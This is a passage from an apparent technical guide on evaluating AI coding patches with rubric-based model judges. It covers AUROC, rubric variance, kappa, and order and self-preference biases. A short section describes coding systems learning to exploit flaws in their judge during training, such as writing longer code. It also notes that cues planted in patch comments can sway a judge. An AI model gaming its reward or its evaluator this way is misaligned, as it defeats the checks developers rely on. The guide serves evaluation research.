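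The *Trace2Eval* judge receives evidence from running the software, including screenshots, unlike the judge used by Gerek and colleagues. Each of the three gradings uses newly collected evidence, so differences between them also reflect differences in that evidence.

Anchors that work for people may not work for a model. *Trace2Eval* revised its anchors until human graders agreed well, then gave the same anchors to the judge. The judge's grades didn't match the human ones closely enough, so *Trace2Eval* gave it more detailed anchors, with rules about evidence and borderline cases. Even then, the judge agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

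Fixed dimensions make scores easier to compare across tasks, but they don't cover a ticket's specific requirements. A rubric written for one task can include those requirements, though each new rubric may also introduce new mistakes.

The simplest method is to ask the judge for one overall mark. This needs no rubric, but it leaves the criteria to the judge, and the mark doesn't show where the patch fell short. Gerek and colleagues cite research in which judges that marked patches one at a time often gave several the same mark.

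### Choosing the best patch

Raghavendra and colleagues designed their rubrics to choose between patches. Two small models each wrote 16 patches for every SWE-bench Verified task. Several methods then scored the patches, and the highest-scoring one became the final answer. The table gives the share of tasks on which that patch passed the benchmark's tests:

| Method of choosing | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
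|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by a model | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a model's own solution | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| One overall mark | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric, writer sees only the ticket | 36.6% | 52.8% |
| Rubric, writer explores the project | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The full rubric method beats the overall mark by 3.5 and 4.0 points, but it also uses a second model that has read the project. When the rubric's writer sees only the ticket, the rubric does slightly worse than the overall mark for one model and 2.6 points better for the other. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the results don't show that splitting a mark into criteria helps by itself.

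Choosing a patch only requires a scorer to rank a passing patch first, which is much easier than measuring every patch accurately. Suppose eight of the 16 patches pass, which gives 64 pairs of a passing and a failing patch. A scorer that ranks one passing patch first and the other seven last still chooses a passing patch, although it gets 56 of the 64 pairs wrong. Another scorer could get 56 pairs right and choose a failing patch, if it ranks that patch first and all eight passing patches above the other failing ones.

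Choosing a patch also happens within one task, so an unusually strict rubric for that task does no harm. A measurement has to rank the weaker patches correctly too, and an average over tasks also depends on the size of the scores.

*SWE-RM* (2025), which trains a model to score patches, concludes that validating a scorer takes more than showing that it can choose the best patch. The scorer must also separate good patches from bad ones in general, and it must be calibrated, so that about 80% of the patches it scores at 0.8 are correct. A rubric score of 0.8 means only that the patch met 80% of the criteria by weight, not that it has an 80% chance of being correct.

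### Do passing patches score higher?

Gerek and colleagues tested how well their rubrics work as a measurement, using 7,291 patches that fifteen systems had submitted for the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The systems date from June 2024 to December 2025 and have pass rates from 25% to 79%. About half of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

Their main statistic is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Within one task, it is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one:

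$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs with the passing patch ahead} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tied pairs}}{\text{all pairs of a passing and a failing patch}}$$

If two passing patches score 0.9 and 0.7 and two failing ones score 0.8 and 0.4, the passing patch scores higher in three of the four passing-failing pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

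Averaged over the 400 tasks with both passing and failing patches, the AUROC was 0.826 (95% interval 0.805 to 0.847). Every passing patch scored above every failing one on 27% of these tasks, and the ranking was no better than chance on 9%. Raghavendra and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.886 for their own rubrics, but they pooled patches from different tasks, which can raise the figure if patches for easy tasks tend to score higher.

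An automatic search had used test results from 85 of the tasks to improve the writer's instructions. This tuning doesn't explain the result, because the AUROC was slightly higher on the other tasks, at 0.838. The AUROC varied more between projects, averaging 0.868 on Django's tasks but only 0.578 on the eight tasks from requests, a web library.

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Passing patches | 0.836 |
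| Reference solutions | 0.814 |
| Failing patches that passed some target tests | 0.719 |
| Failing patches that passed all target tests but broke a regression test | 0.684 |
| Failing patches that passed no target test | 0.474 |
| All failing patches | 0.513 |

Reference solutions averaged 0.814, so the score should not be read as a percentage of the work done. Only 12% of them met every criterion, and 9% scored below 0.5. A reference solution could lose points because a criterion was unnecessary, the solution had a real weakness or the judge made a mistake, and the averages don't show which. Passing AI patches scored slightly higher on average, but this doesn't show that they are better, because the reference average includes 65 tasks that no system solved, whose rubrics may have been harder to satisfy.

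A team with reference solutions could use them as control patches, as ExpertCrowd-SWE does, and review any rubric on which the known good patch scores badly.

Passing patches that resembled the reference solution scored 0.872 on average, compared with 0.777 for those written differently. The gap was widest for criteria about which files to change, so some criteria seem to describe one particular solution. The model that wrote the criteria may have inferred that solution from the project's code or remembered it from training, since it was trained after the benchmark became public. Resemblance to the reference can't account for the whole result, though, because passing patches written differently still scored well above failing ones (AUROC 0.763).

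### Failing patches with high scores

Of the 3,606 failing patches, 645 (17.9%) scored at least as high as the average passing patch. Gerek and colleagues call these cases lenient. Some are correct patches that failed because the tests were faulty, like the date-field fixes, some are near misses that deserve most of the credit, and the rest are patches the judge scored too high.

Faros' *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* tries to separate these explanations. An AI analyst read 152 lenient cases from about 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and put each into a category:

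| Category | Share |
|---|---|
| Near miss, with the right cause and fix but some smaller fault | 47% |
| Valid solution with a different design | 23% |
| Broken import, junk file or similar defect | 12% |
| Incomplete work or placeholder code | 9% |
| Requested change works but an existing feature breaks | 7% |
| Faulty rubric | 1% |

Faros counts only the broken and incomplete patches, about a fifth of the cases, as errors by its judge. But it says broken imports are also typical of the near misses. If a patch can't be loaded, the judge is wrong to mark criteria about how it runs as met, however good the idea behind the patch. The true share of judge errors could therefore be well above a fifth.

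In one serious miss, a patch to the astronomy library Astropy scored 0.943 even though Python can't load the patched file and every test that needs it fails. The patch handles the request sensibly in the right places, but it also inserts a stray fragment of code into another function. The fragment is visible in the patch, but no criterion covered whether the code was valid Python. A syntax check would have caught the error without a working copy of the project, and could be used to reject invalid patches before the judge scores them.

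About 8% of passing patches scored no higher than the average failing patch. In an example from Raghavendra and colleagues, the plotting library Matplotlib crashes when a user saves a figure that contains a smaller inset plot. One patch prevents the crash by making the layout code treat the inset as having no size. It passes the tests, but the saved figure no longer leaves room for the inset. The rubric included a check that the inset kept its position and size, so the patch lost points for a real fault.

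Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 review cases in which a patch passed its tests but scored below 0.7. GPT-5 judged 54% of the rubric-based objections useful, and most of these concerned a missed cause or an unhandled case. The other 46% included objections based on requiring one particular fix and objections that repeated each other.

### Ranking systems by their failures

A useful partial-credit score should reflect differences among failing patches. Gerek and colleagues averaged each system's scores over its failing patches only, ranked the fifteen systems by that average, and compared that ranking with the ranking by pass rate.

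The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.968. This statistic is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. If d is the difference between a system's two ranks and n the number of systems,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

With fifteen systems, a value of 0.968 could mean that three systems held the same place in both rankings, ten differed by one place and two differed by two.

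Systems don't all fail the same tasks, so part of the agreement could come from differences in task difficulty. When the comparison used only failing patches for the same task, the correlation was still 0.950. On the 42 tasks that every system failed, it was 0.914. The automatic search doesn't explain the agreement either, because it rewarded rubrics for giving passing patches full marks and failing patches less than full marks, regardless of how they ranked the failing patches.

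The score therefore contains information about failing patches that pass/fail scoring discards. On the 42 tasks that no system solved, pass/fail scoring can't separate the systems, but the rubric scores rank them in nearly the same order as on the full benchmark. That is encouraging for benchmarks so hard that most pass rates are near zero.

It is less clear that the score measures how close a failing patch came to working. There are at least three possible reasons why stronger systems' failures score higher:

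- Their failing patches may really be closer to correct. The test records support this in part, since patches that passed some target tests averaged 0.719 and those that passed none averaged 0.474.
- More of their failing patches may be correct work that faulty tests rejected. Tasks that every system fails are especially likely to have such tests, as the date-field example shows.
- Stronger systems may write wrong code that looks more convincing. Among the 2,999 failing patches that passed no target test, the correlation was again 0.968, and there the test results can't show whether the higher-scoring patches were any closer.

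For an independent check, developers could rank failing patches by how close they are to finished, or estimate repair times as METR did. Gerek and colleagues propose human rankings for this purpose but have not collected any.

A second ranking that nearly matches the first adds little for an evaluator who already has reliable pass rates. The score would be more useful for separating systems with similar pass rates, but a correlation across systems with pass rates from 25% to 79% barely tests whether it can. Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a similar result for six models on SWE-Bench Pro, with a correlation of 0.94, which is what swapping two neighbours in a ranking of six would give.

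The rubric score also gives buyers little help in judging whether a particular patch from a leading system works. The average score gap between passing and failing patches was 0.480 for the weakest system but only 0.062 for the strongest.

The result matters commercially because Faros uses the same score in Time Machine, its product for comparing AI systems on a customer's past tickets. Those tickets often have no usable tests, so customers can't repeat this check on their own work. The company has published the rubrics, the verdicts and a script that recalculates the results, so outsiders can check the benchmark study.

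### Wrong criteria and wrong verdicts

A rubric score can be wrong because the criteria are wrong or because the judge misreads the patch, and these errors need different fixes. The criteria may require something the ticket leaves open, like the fallback text, or omit something the ticket requires.

Another Django ticket asks for new default permissions for uploaded files, and the reference solution changes one line. Four systems submitted patches that made only that change. The judge gave three of them 0.76 and the other 0.24, so it was wrong about at least one.

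The difference is large because that one line decides four of the nine criteria, which carry 11 of the 21 points. If the judge misreads the line, the patch can lose more than half of its score. As with correlated tests, four criteria that depend on the same line provide little more information than one.

The rubric for this task is also flawed. The reference solution loses 5 points for not updating documentation and tests. Two of the criteria involved have a weight of 2, although the rubric writer's instructions allow at most 1 for such work. An evaluator could check the weights automatically before grading starts.

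Errors in the rubric and errors by the judge can affect the same score. In a third Django task, a patch that passed its tests scored only 0.083. The rubric correctly identified a feature that the patch broke, but two of its criteria required the same method as the reference solution, and the judge wrongly marked three others as unmet. Marking those three as met would have raised the score to 0.375.

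| Error | How to look for it |
|---|---|
| A criterion demands something the ticket leaves open | Grade the reference solution and other valid solutions |
| The rubric omits a requirement | Have an expert list the requirements without seeing the rubric |
| The judge misreads a patch | Have a person check a sample of verdicts, and compare patches with identical changes |

Reading a rubric won't reliably reveal what it leaves out, so the second check needs an expert who starts from the ticket. Human revision seems worth the effort. Gerek and colleagues describe an earlier project in which developers edited model-written rubrics, and the judge's grades matched human grades more often with the edited versions than with the unedited ones.

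### Regrading a patch and rewriting its rubric

To measure repeatability, Gerek and colleagues took 100 tasks with four patches each and graded every patch five times with the same rubric. The standard deviation of a patch's five scores averaged 0.020. Most patches got the same score all five times, and the scores of middling patches varied most.

Letting the judge reason for longer made it less consistent. The standard deviation rose to 0.030, and the judge produced about ten times as much text. It's unclear which setting was more accurate, since a judge can make the same mistake every time.

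The rubric writer's ability also affects the judge's consistency. In a small test by Raghavendra and colleagues, the same judge changed its verdict at least once in five gradings on 2% of criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9% of those written by the weaker Qwen3-32B.

Rewriting the rubric changed scores much more than regrading did. With three separately written rubrics for each task, the standard deviation between rubrics was 0.081, four times that from regrading. Two rubrics' scores for the same patch differed by 0.11 on average. Two rubrics ranked a task's four patches identically on only about a third of the tasks.

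Scores from different rubrics should not be compared directly. Rewriting a rubric typically changes a patch's score by at least 0.1, so a patch that scores 0.75 under the first version isn't necessarily better than one that scores 0.65 under the second. If the rubric changes, the evaluator has to regrade the old patches. Different tasks always have different rubrics, so scores of 0.8 on one task and 0.6 on another don't show which patch is nearer to completion. Two systems can still be compared by their average scores if both attempted the same tasks and were graded with the same rubrics.

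Faros' product page gives only the smaller figure, a typical variation of about 0.02 between gradings. That figure measures variation in the judge's scoring and excludes chance differences in how the rubric is written.

If an evaluator writes R rubrics for a task and grades a patch J times with each, the standard deviation of the average score is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.081^2 + 0.020^2/J}{R}}$$

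Grading once with one rubric gives about 0.083. Grading five times with the same rubric reduces this only to about 0.082, while grading once with each of three rubrics reduces it to 0.048. A rubric costs about $0.25 and each grading about half a cent, so scoring fifteen patches once per rubric costs roughly $0.33 with one rubric and $1 with three.

Averages over many tasks are much steadier. If the errors on different tasks are independent, this source of error gives a system's average over 100 tasks a standard deviation of only about 0.008. In the study, the AUROC stayed between 0.818 and 0.842 across the three sets of rubrics. But neither more tasks nor more rubrics from the same writer will remove a shared bias, such as a preference for patches that resemble the reference solution.

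## Testing whether the judge can be relied on

A model judge needs testing on the kind of code it will grade. Repeatability is how far the same submission gets the same score when the judge grades it again, and validity is how far the score measures what the evaluator says it measures. Five checks find most of the common problems:

| Check | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|
| Grade the same submissions again | Verdicts change from run to run |
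| Use a judge from another company | The judges often disagree, or systems change places |
| Have several people grade a sample | The judge disagrees with people more than they disagree with each other |
| Reverse the order of two candidates | The choice depends on which one comes first |
| Rewrite the code without changing its behaviour | The score changes |

Only the third check needs human graders, so an evaluator can run the others on hundreds of submissions.

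### Agreement beyond chance

Several of these checks compare two sets of verdicts, and the percentage that agree can be misleading. If 95% of criteria are met, a judge that answers "met" every time agrees with a perfect grader 95% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both graders kept their own proportions of yes and no but gave their verdicts at random, then

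$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this invented example, a person and a judge each grade two sets of 100 criteria:

| | Most criteria met | Half the criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Both say met | 90 | 45 |
| Only the person says met | 5 | 5 |
| Only the judge says met | 5 | 5 |
| Both say not met | 0 | 45 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
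| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 50% |
| Kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |

In the first set, each grader marks 95% of criteria as "met", so by chance they would both say "met" on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of criteria and both say "not met" on another 0.25%. The judge missed all five criteria that the person marked as unmet, a failure that shows up in kappa but not in the raw agreement.

Kappa also depends on the share of criteria that are met. A judge that is right about 95% of met criteria and 95% of unmet ones has a kappa of 0.90 when half the criteria are met, but only 0.63 when 95% are. Kappa also doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict, so an evaluator should publish the four counts as well.

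### Three checks in SWE Atlas

In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) ran the first three checks on model judges for their own benchmark. The benchmark's 284 tasks involve answering questions about a codebase, writing tests, or refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). Experts wrote the rubrics, and a judge answers yes or no to each criterion.

The judge strongly affects the results. On refactoring tasks, models passed the tests 60% to 80% of the time but met all the must-have criteria roughly 15 to 40 percentage points less often.

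| Comparison | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, five gradings | 510 criteria | Unanimous on 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,306 verdicts | Kappa 0.746 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 1,306 verdicts | Kappa 0.837 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 1,306 verdicts | Kappa 0.739 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and people | 200 verdicts | Kappa 0.78 |
| GPT-5 and people | 200 verdicts | Kappa 0.84 |
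| Claude Opus 4.5 and people | 200 verdicts | Kappa 0.88 |

Repeatability is excellent, with mixed verdicts on only about four criteria. But the sample was 30 written answers to questions about code, so it doesn't show how repeatable verdicts on patches are. Comparing three judges also helps to find an unusual one. Both lower agreement values involve Claude Opus 4.6, so its verdicts are the first to examine, although they may be the correct ones.

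Agreement with people is also high. If half the criteria were met, a kappa of 0.88 corresponds to agreement on 94% of verdicts, and 0.84 to 92%. That is a difference of about four verdicts in 200, which is too small to show that Opus 4.5 is the better judge.

Even 94% may not be enough for the question-answering tasks. An answer must meet every criterion (10.5 on average), so errors compound as they do with blockers. If the judge has a 6% chance of wrongly rejecting each met criterion, and these errors are independent, a flawless answer with ten criteria passes only 54% of the time.

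Raghavendra and colleagues advise comparing only scores from the same version of the same judge. Changing the judge, like changing the rubric, therefore requires regrading the old submissions.

### Comparing the judge with several people

One person's verdicts are not a reliable standard, since the maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that had previously been merged. At least two people should grade the same sample independently, without knowing which system wrote what. The judge's agreement with them can then be compared with their agreement with each other.

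If human graders disagree too much, their instructions need improving before anyone tests a judge. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) rejected an existing set of 6,253 human ratings of code summaries, mainly because the graders agreed too little. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that allows for several graders and ordered scales, was only about 0.2. Nine new graders with clear guidelines reached between 0.56 and 0.81 on a new set. For how fully summaries of Java code covered its contents, the new graders' alpha was 0.81, while GPT-4-turbo's alpha against their median rating was 0.58.

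For matters of preference, even human agreement can be modest. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, tested 13 judges on choices that developers had made between two AI answers:

| Setting | Best judge matches the developer | Majority of other people matches the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Code completion | 68% | 83% |
| Chat about code | 67% | 70% |
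| Requested edits | 56% | 67% |

Random guessing would match 50% of the time. The judges' figures include only cases where the judge made the same choice in both orders, which inflates them, and the human figures come from just 30 examples per setting. In chat, the best judge may therefore do about as well as other people or much worse.

### How many levels a criterion should have

Adding a middle level to yes/no criteria usually lowers agreement between graders. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this on AI-written research reports, not code. Nine experts and three model judges graded 303 reports against detailed rubrics.

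Sharma and colleagues measured agreement between the judge and the experts with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each level. A level's F1 score combines the share of the judge's verdicts at that level that were right with the share of the experts' verdicts at that level that the judge matched. Macro F1 was between 0.72 and 0.76 with two levels, and between 0.53 and 0.57 with three. The researchers conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to distinguish between systems.

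The fall in agreement doesn't establish this. They produced the two-level verdicts by counting every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". Merging levels can turn a disagreement into an agreement, but never the reverse. An invented set of 100 verdicts gives nearly the same figures as theirs:

| | Judge: full | Judge: partial | Judge: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person: full | 37 | 9 | 4 | 50 |
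| Person: partial | 9 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| Person: none | 4 | 6 | 20 | 30 |

Here the judge assigns each level as often as the person does, so the F1 score for a level is the number of matches divided by the number of times the person assigned it. With three levels, macro F1 is the average of 37/50, 5/20 and 20/30, or 0.55. Merging "partial" with "none" raises it to 0.74.

But the scores themselves are slightly more accurate with three levels. If partial credit is worth 0.5, the judge's score for a criterion differs from the person's by 0.23 on average, compared with 0.26 for two levels. Agreement is also higher with three levels when measured by weighted kappa, which treats a one-level disagreement as less serious than a two-level one. If a one-level disagreement counts a quarter as much, weighted kappa is 0.59 with three levels, compared with an ordinary kappa of 0.48 with two.

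The published system scores somewhat support the claim that partial credit doesn't help tell systems apart. Google's research agent led Perplexity's by 12.8 points with two scoring levels and by 11.1 with three, and the order of the three agents stayed the same. However, a smaller gap can be easier to detect if scores vary less from task to task. A small pilot would show whether they do.

Two levels are enough for a criterion that checks one fact, such as whether a patch changes a certain file. A middle level is more useful for a broad criterion such as "handles time zones", if people can agree on what belongs in it. In the invented table, the judge matched only 5 of the person's 20 "partial" verdicts, which suggests this level needs a clearer description.

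### One overall grade or many small ones

More detailed grading methods don't necessarily give more accurate scores. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five methods of grading open-ended answers with a model:

- A single rubric guides the judge's score.
- A model refines the rubric first.
- The judge works through a list of items.
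- The method breaks the criteria down into smaller ones.
- A program called DSPy tunes the judge's instructions automatically.

The judge's error was the average distance between its score and an expert's, as a share of the scale. The single rubric had the lowest error, 9 to 25 percentage points below that of the baseline judges. Breaking the criteria down did consistently worse than the simpler methods. The list of items had no overall advantage, though it may help small models or tasks with many criteria.

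These tests covered persuasive essays, two sets of biology tasks and responses to harmful requests. None involved grading code, so they don't show that detailed rubrics work badly for patches. Their results are consistent with the patch-selection results described earlier, where splitting an overall mark into criteria brought no clear gain by itself. An evaluator can use a single overall grade as a baseline and keep a more detailed rubric only if its grades match people's grades more closely or if the separate verdicts are useful for diagnosis.

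Longer wording can also reduce accuracy. Two-level agreement with experts rose by 1 to 3 points when Sharma and colleagues added short examples to their criteria, but fell by about 20 points when a language model expanded and rephrased the criteria.

### Why repeatable verdicts can be wrong

Repeated grading reveals only errors that vary between runs. If a judge never notices time-zone mistakes, it will give full marks every time to Patch C, the log filter that mishandles time zones, and averaging five gradings would not help. For the same reason, the small variation between gradings in the Faros AI study does not rule out consistent errors. Agreement between different judges is better evidence of reliability, but models with similar training can miss the same errors.

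Crupi and colleagues tested eight models as judges of 2,686 short functions and checked their judgments against test results. Each model had to decide from a description whether a function was correct. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, but its agreement with the test results, measured by kappa, was only 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. It accepted half of the incorrect Java functions.

They also read a sample of errors from all eight judges. When a judge accepted incorrect code, the most common reason was that it overlooked a bug (37%), followed by missing information about the surrounding code (32%) and an ambiguous description (27%). When a judge rejected correct code, the most common reason (33%) was that it criticised statements that weren't in the function or reported features as missing when they were there.

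### Rewriting code without changing its behaviour

Crupi and colleagues tested whether correct verdicts came from understanding the code. They took 332 correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had judged to be correct. They then made two new versions of each, one with a deliberate bug and one with a change that didn't affect its behavior, such as a renamed variable, a different kind of loop or an unused statement.

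GPT-4-turbo changed its verdict to "incorrect" on 21% of the harmless Java rewrites and 36% of the Python ones. It also rejected at least 88% of the versions with bugs, and 97% of those in Python. These high rates alone don't show that the judge is reliable, because a judge that rejects any unfamiliar code will also catch many bugs. If half of the altered Python functions had bugs, 27% of the judge's rejections would be of correct code.

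Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, because verdicts on the rewritten versions were compared with the judge's earlier verdicts on the originals. An evaluator who repeats the test should regrade the originals at the same time and subtract the share of their verdicts that change.

GPT-4-turbo is now several generations old, and newer judges may do better. The check is still easy to run on any judge, because a program can make the rewrites and the project's tests can confirm that they don't change the code's behaviour.

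The judge's instructions need a similar check. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) left the code unchanged and added irrelevant cues to the prompt, such as appeals to authority or distracting text. A GPT-based judge picked the correct unit test from a pair 77.5% of the time without a cue and 62.5% of the time with distracting text. Cues that pointed to the right answer raised accuracy, so a judge can appear accurate because of how the evaluator worded the prompt. The safest prompt omits model names and any claims about who checked the code. Comments in a patch can contain the same cues, so the evaluator can also test the judge with such claims inserted in the comments.

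Zhao and colleagues also counted how often judges returned a usable verdict. One small Qwen model did so about 99% of the time, and another configuration only about 44%. Dropping the cases without a usable verdict can bias a comparison if one system's code causes more of them.

### Reversing the order of candidates

Some evaluators show the judge two submissions and ask which is better. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer to a programming task. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, choosing correctly 82% of the time on average. Several older models were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

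Moving the correct answer from first place to second changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to choose the second answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected.

The order of the answers can matter even more on general questions. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that reversing the order changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons by four older families of open models. A judge choosing at random would change its verdict half the time. These judges did worse because they often chose by position, picking the first answer 78% of the time.

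The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge in both orders and record a tie if the winner changes. This removes the advantage of one position, but it also discards any real preference the judge had in those cases. The share of reversed verdicts is worth reporting, because a judge that often reverses its verdict provides little information.

Scoring each submission separately avoids the problem of order but creates more ties. When Jiang and colleagues asked judges to score answers from 1 to 5, about half of the pairs got equal scores. One model, QwQ-32B, scored the correct answer higher in 46% of pairs, lower in 7%, and tied the rest. Breaking those ties at random would make it right 69% of the time, compared with about 76% when it compared the two answers directly.

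A rubric judge that grades one patch at a time may answer many criteria in a single call. Shuffling the criteria shows whether their order affects the verdicts, just as reversing the candidates does for a judge that compares patches.

### Whether judges favour their own family

A judge may come from the same company as one of the systems it grades. It isn't enough to check whether such a judge gives its own family high marks, because that family may deserve them. Awuni and colleagues therefore compare the support that one family's answers get from different judges. If P(j, f) is the average support that judge j gives to family f, then with four families the extra support is

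$$\text{lift}_f = P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \ne f} P(j,f)$$

Qwen's judge gave Qwen's answers an average score of 0.620, while the other three judges gave them 0.544. For Yi, a weaker family, the figures were 0.497 and 0.421. Each judge therefore scored its own family 7.6 points higher than the other judges did. Comparing each judge's scores for its own family with its scores for the others would have suggested a large bias for Qwen (16 points) and none for Yi.

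The lift was positive for all four model families, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Judges found text from their own family easier to predict, which accounted for 61% of the effect in the statistical model. The prompts were general and the AI models date from 2024, so the figures may not apply to current judges of code.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether judges favour code they wrote themselves. They turned 5,685 tests for short programs into yes/no criteria, asked judges which ones each program would pass, and ran the tests to get the right answers. Eight of the 12 judges were significantly more likely to pass their own failing code than failing code from unrelated models.

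GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 97%, and also the strongest self-preference. It wrongly passed its own failing code about 20 times as often as failing code from other model families. The ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8. Whatever their cause, these errors inflate a system's score when a model judges its own code. The ratios probably overstate favouritism, because GPT-5 fails mostly on hard problems, and a judge that misunderstands a problem will often accept code with the same misunderstanding. However, Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remained when they controlled for difficulty.

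On a separate instruction-following benchmark, a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it. On medical chat answers, self-preference changed scores by up to 10 points.

Crupi and colleagues found less worrying results, with GPT-4-turbo overrating its own functions by a negligible amount. All eight judges seemed to underrate human code much more than AI-written code, but the comparison is not quite fair because every human-written function was correct and could only be underrated. Among correct functions, GPT-4-turbo accepted 72% of all the Java ones but 53% of the human-written ones. Even this gap may partly reflect difficulty, since the AI systems probably solved the easier problems.

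SWE Atlas uses Claude Opus 4.5 to grade other Claude models alongside their competitors. Its agreement figures pool answers from Claude and GPT models, so they can't show whether the judge is more lenient towards one family. An evaluator can check for this by grading every system with a second judge from another company and comparing the systems' leads under the two judges.

### Longer and tidier code

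Recent evidence on length mostly concerns the text around the code. Mittal and colleagues found that in chats about programming, judges preferred longer explanations, while developers preferred shorter ones. This doesn't show that judges prefer longer programs. For code completion, judges gave too much weight to whether the code matched the requested function and too little to its clarity.

The appearance of code can change a judge's score. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), replacing variable names with random strings of letters raised judges' scores, and longer strings raised them more, though people would probably find such code harder to follow. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes judges that reward tidy structure and descriptive comments but miss faults that appear only when the code runs. In one example, the judge gave 4 out of 5 and a person gave 2.

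Jiang and colleagues found that removing comments made judges slightly less accurate on average, probably because comments also help a reader follow the code.

A direct test is to add unused functions or repeated code to a patch and grade it again. The score should stay the same or fall. Patches A and B from the log-filter example are a suitable pair because they behave alike, although B duplicates 300 lines.

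### What judge errors do to a comparison

Random errors and biased errors affect a comparison differently. Suppose a system truly meets a share q of the criteria. If the judge marks a share a of the met criteria as met, and wrongly marks a share b of the unmet ones as met, the measured share is

$$q' = aq + b(1-q)$$

If a and b are the same for two systems, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by a − b. The table shows two systems, X and Y, that truly meet 70% and 60% of the criteria. In the second column of results, the judge is right 90% of the time for both. In the third, it is just as accurate for X but wrongly passes 40% of Y's unmet criteria.

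| | True share | Equal errors | Lenient towards Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 70% | 66% | 66% |
| System Y | 60% | 58% | 70% |
| X's lead | 10 points | 8 points | −4 points |

If the judge errs equally often on both systems, the measured lead shrinks from 10 points to 8. The evaluator then needs about 1.6 times as many tasks to detect it, assuming the noise stays the same. If the judge is lenient towards Y, the order reverses, and adding tasks can't correct that. The systems would tie if the judge wrongly passed 30% of Y's unmet criteria.

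A person can estimate a and b by checking a random sample of verdicts, and the evaluator can then correct the measured share:

$$q = \frac{q' - b}{a - b}$$

For Y this gives (0.70 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40) = 0.60, the true share. The evaluator has to make the estimates separately for each system, because pooling them would hide the bias the evaluator is looking for. With only 50 unmet criteria per system, an estimate of 10% for b has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way.

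A judge's error rate can differ between the systems it assesses even if it favours none of them. On coding tasks, Jiang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge chose correctly in 90% of pairs of answers written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but in only 73% of pairs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 4 Sonnet as a judge showed a similar gap, at 87% and 69%, so self-preference can't be the whole explanation. The two systems' pairs covered different problems, and a stronger system's mistakes may also be harder to spot, which would tend to make judges overrate stronger systems.

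### Judges as training rewards

Developers also use judges to train coding systems. The system produces code, the judge scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The system can therefore learn to exploit any flaw in the judge.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, argues that no fixed reward stays effective as an AI system improves, so developers have to keep improving the checks during training. Tests and judges only approximate what the user wants, and training widens the gap. For example, a judge that reads the code for a web page may reward length, so the system learns to write more. A judge that opens the page and uses it is harder to fool in this way.

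A judge that agreed with people before training may therefore disagree with them about the code the model learns to write. Developers need to compare the judge with people again on recent outputs, and to measure the final system with tests, people or a judge not used in its training.

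## Measuring maintainability without asking a judge

Maintainability is how easily someone can understand, fix and extend code later. An evaluator can estimate it for passing code without asking a judge, either by counting properties of the code or by requesting a further change and seeing how well it goes.

### Counting properties of the code

A static measure is a number that a program computes from the code without running it. Four are common:

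- Duplication is the share of lines that repeat other lines, exactly or nearly.
- Cyclomatic complexity counts the separate paths through a function. It starts at 1, and each `if`, each loop and, in many tools, each `and` or `or` adds 1.
- The size of the change is the number of lines a patch adds, removes or edits.
- Linter warnings come from a linter, a program that searches code for patterns that often indicate mistakes or poor style.

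This example shows two ways of deciding whether a log tool should display an entry:

```python
# Version 1
def keep(entry, start, end, level):
    if start and entry.time < start:
        return False
    if end and entry.time > end:
        return False
    if level and entry.level != level:
        return False
    return True

# Version 2
def after_start(entry, start):
    return not start or entry.time >= start

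def before_end(entry, end):
    return not end or entry.time <= end

def right_level(entry, level):
    return not level or entry.level == level

def keep(entry, start, end, level):
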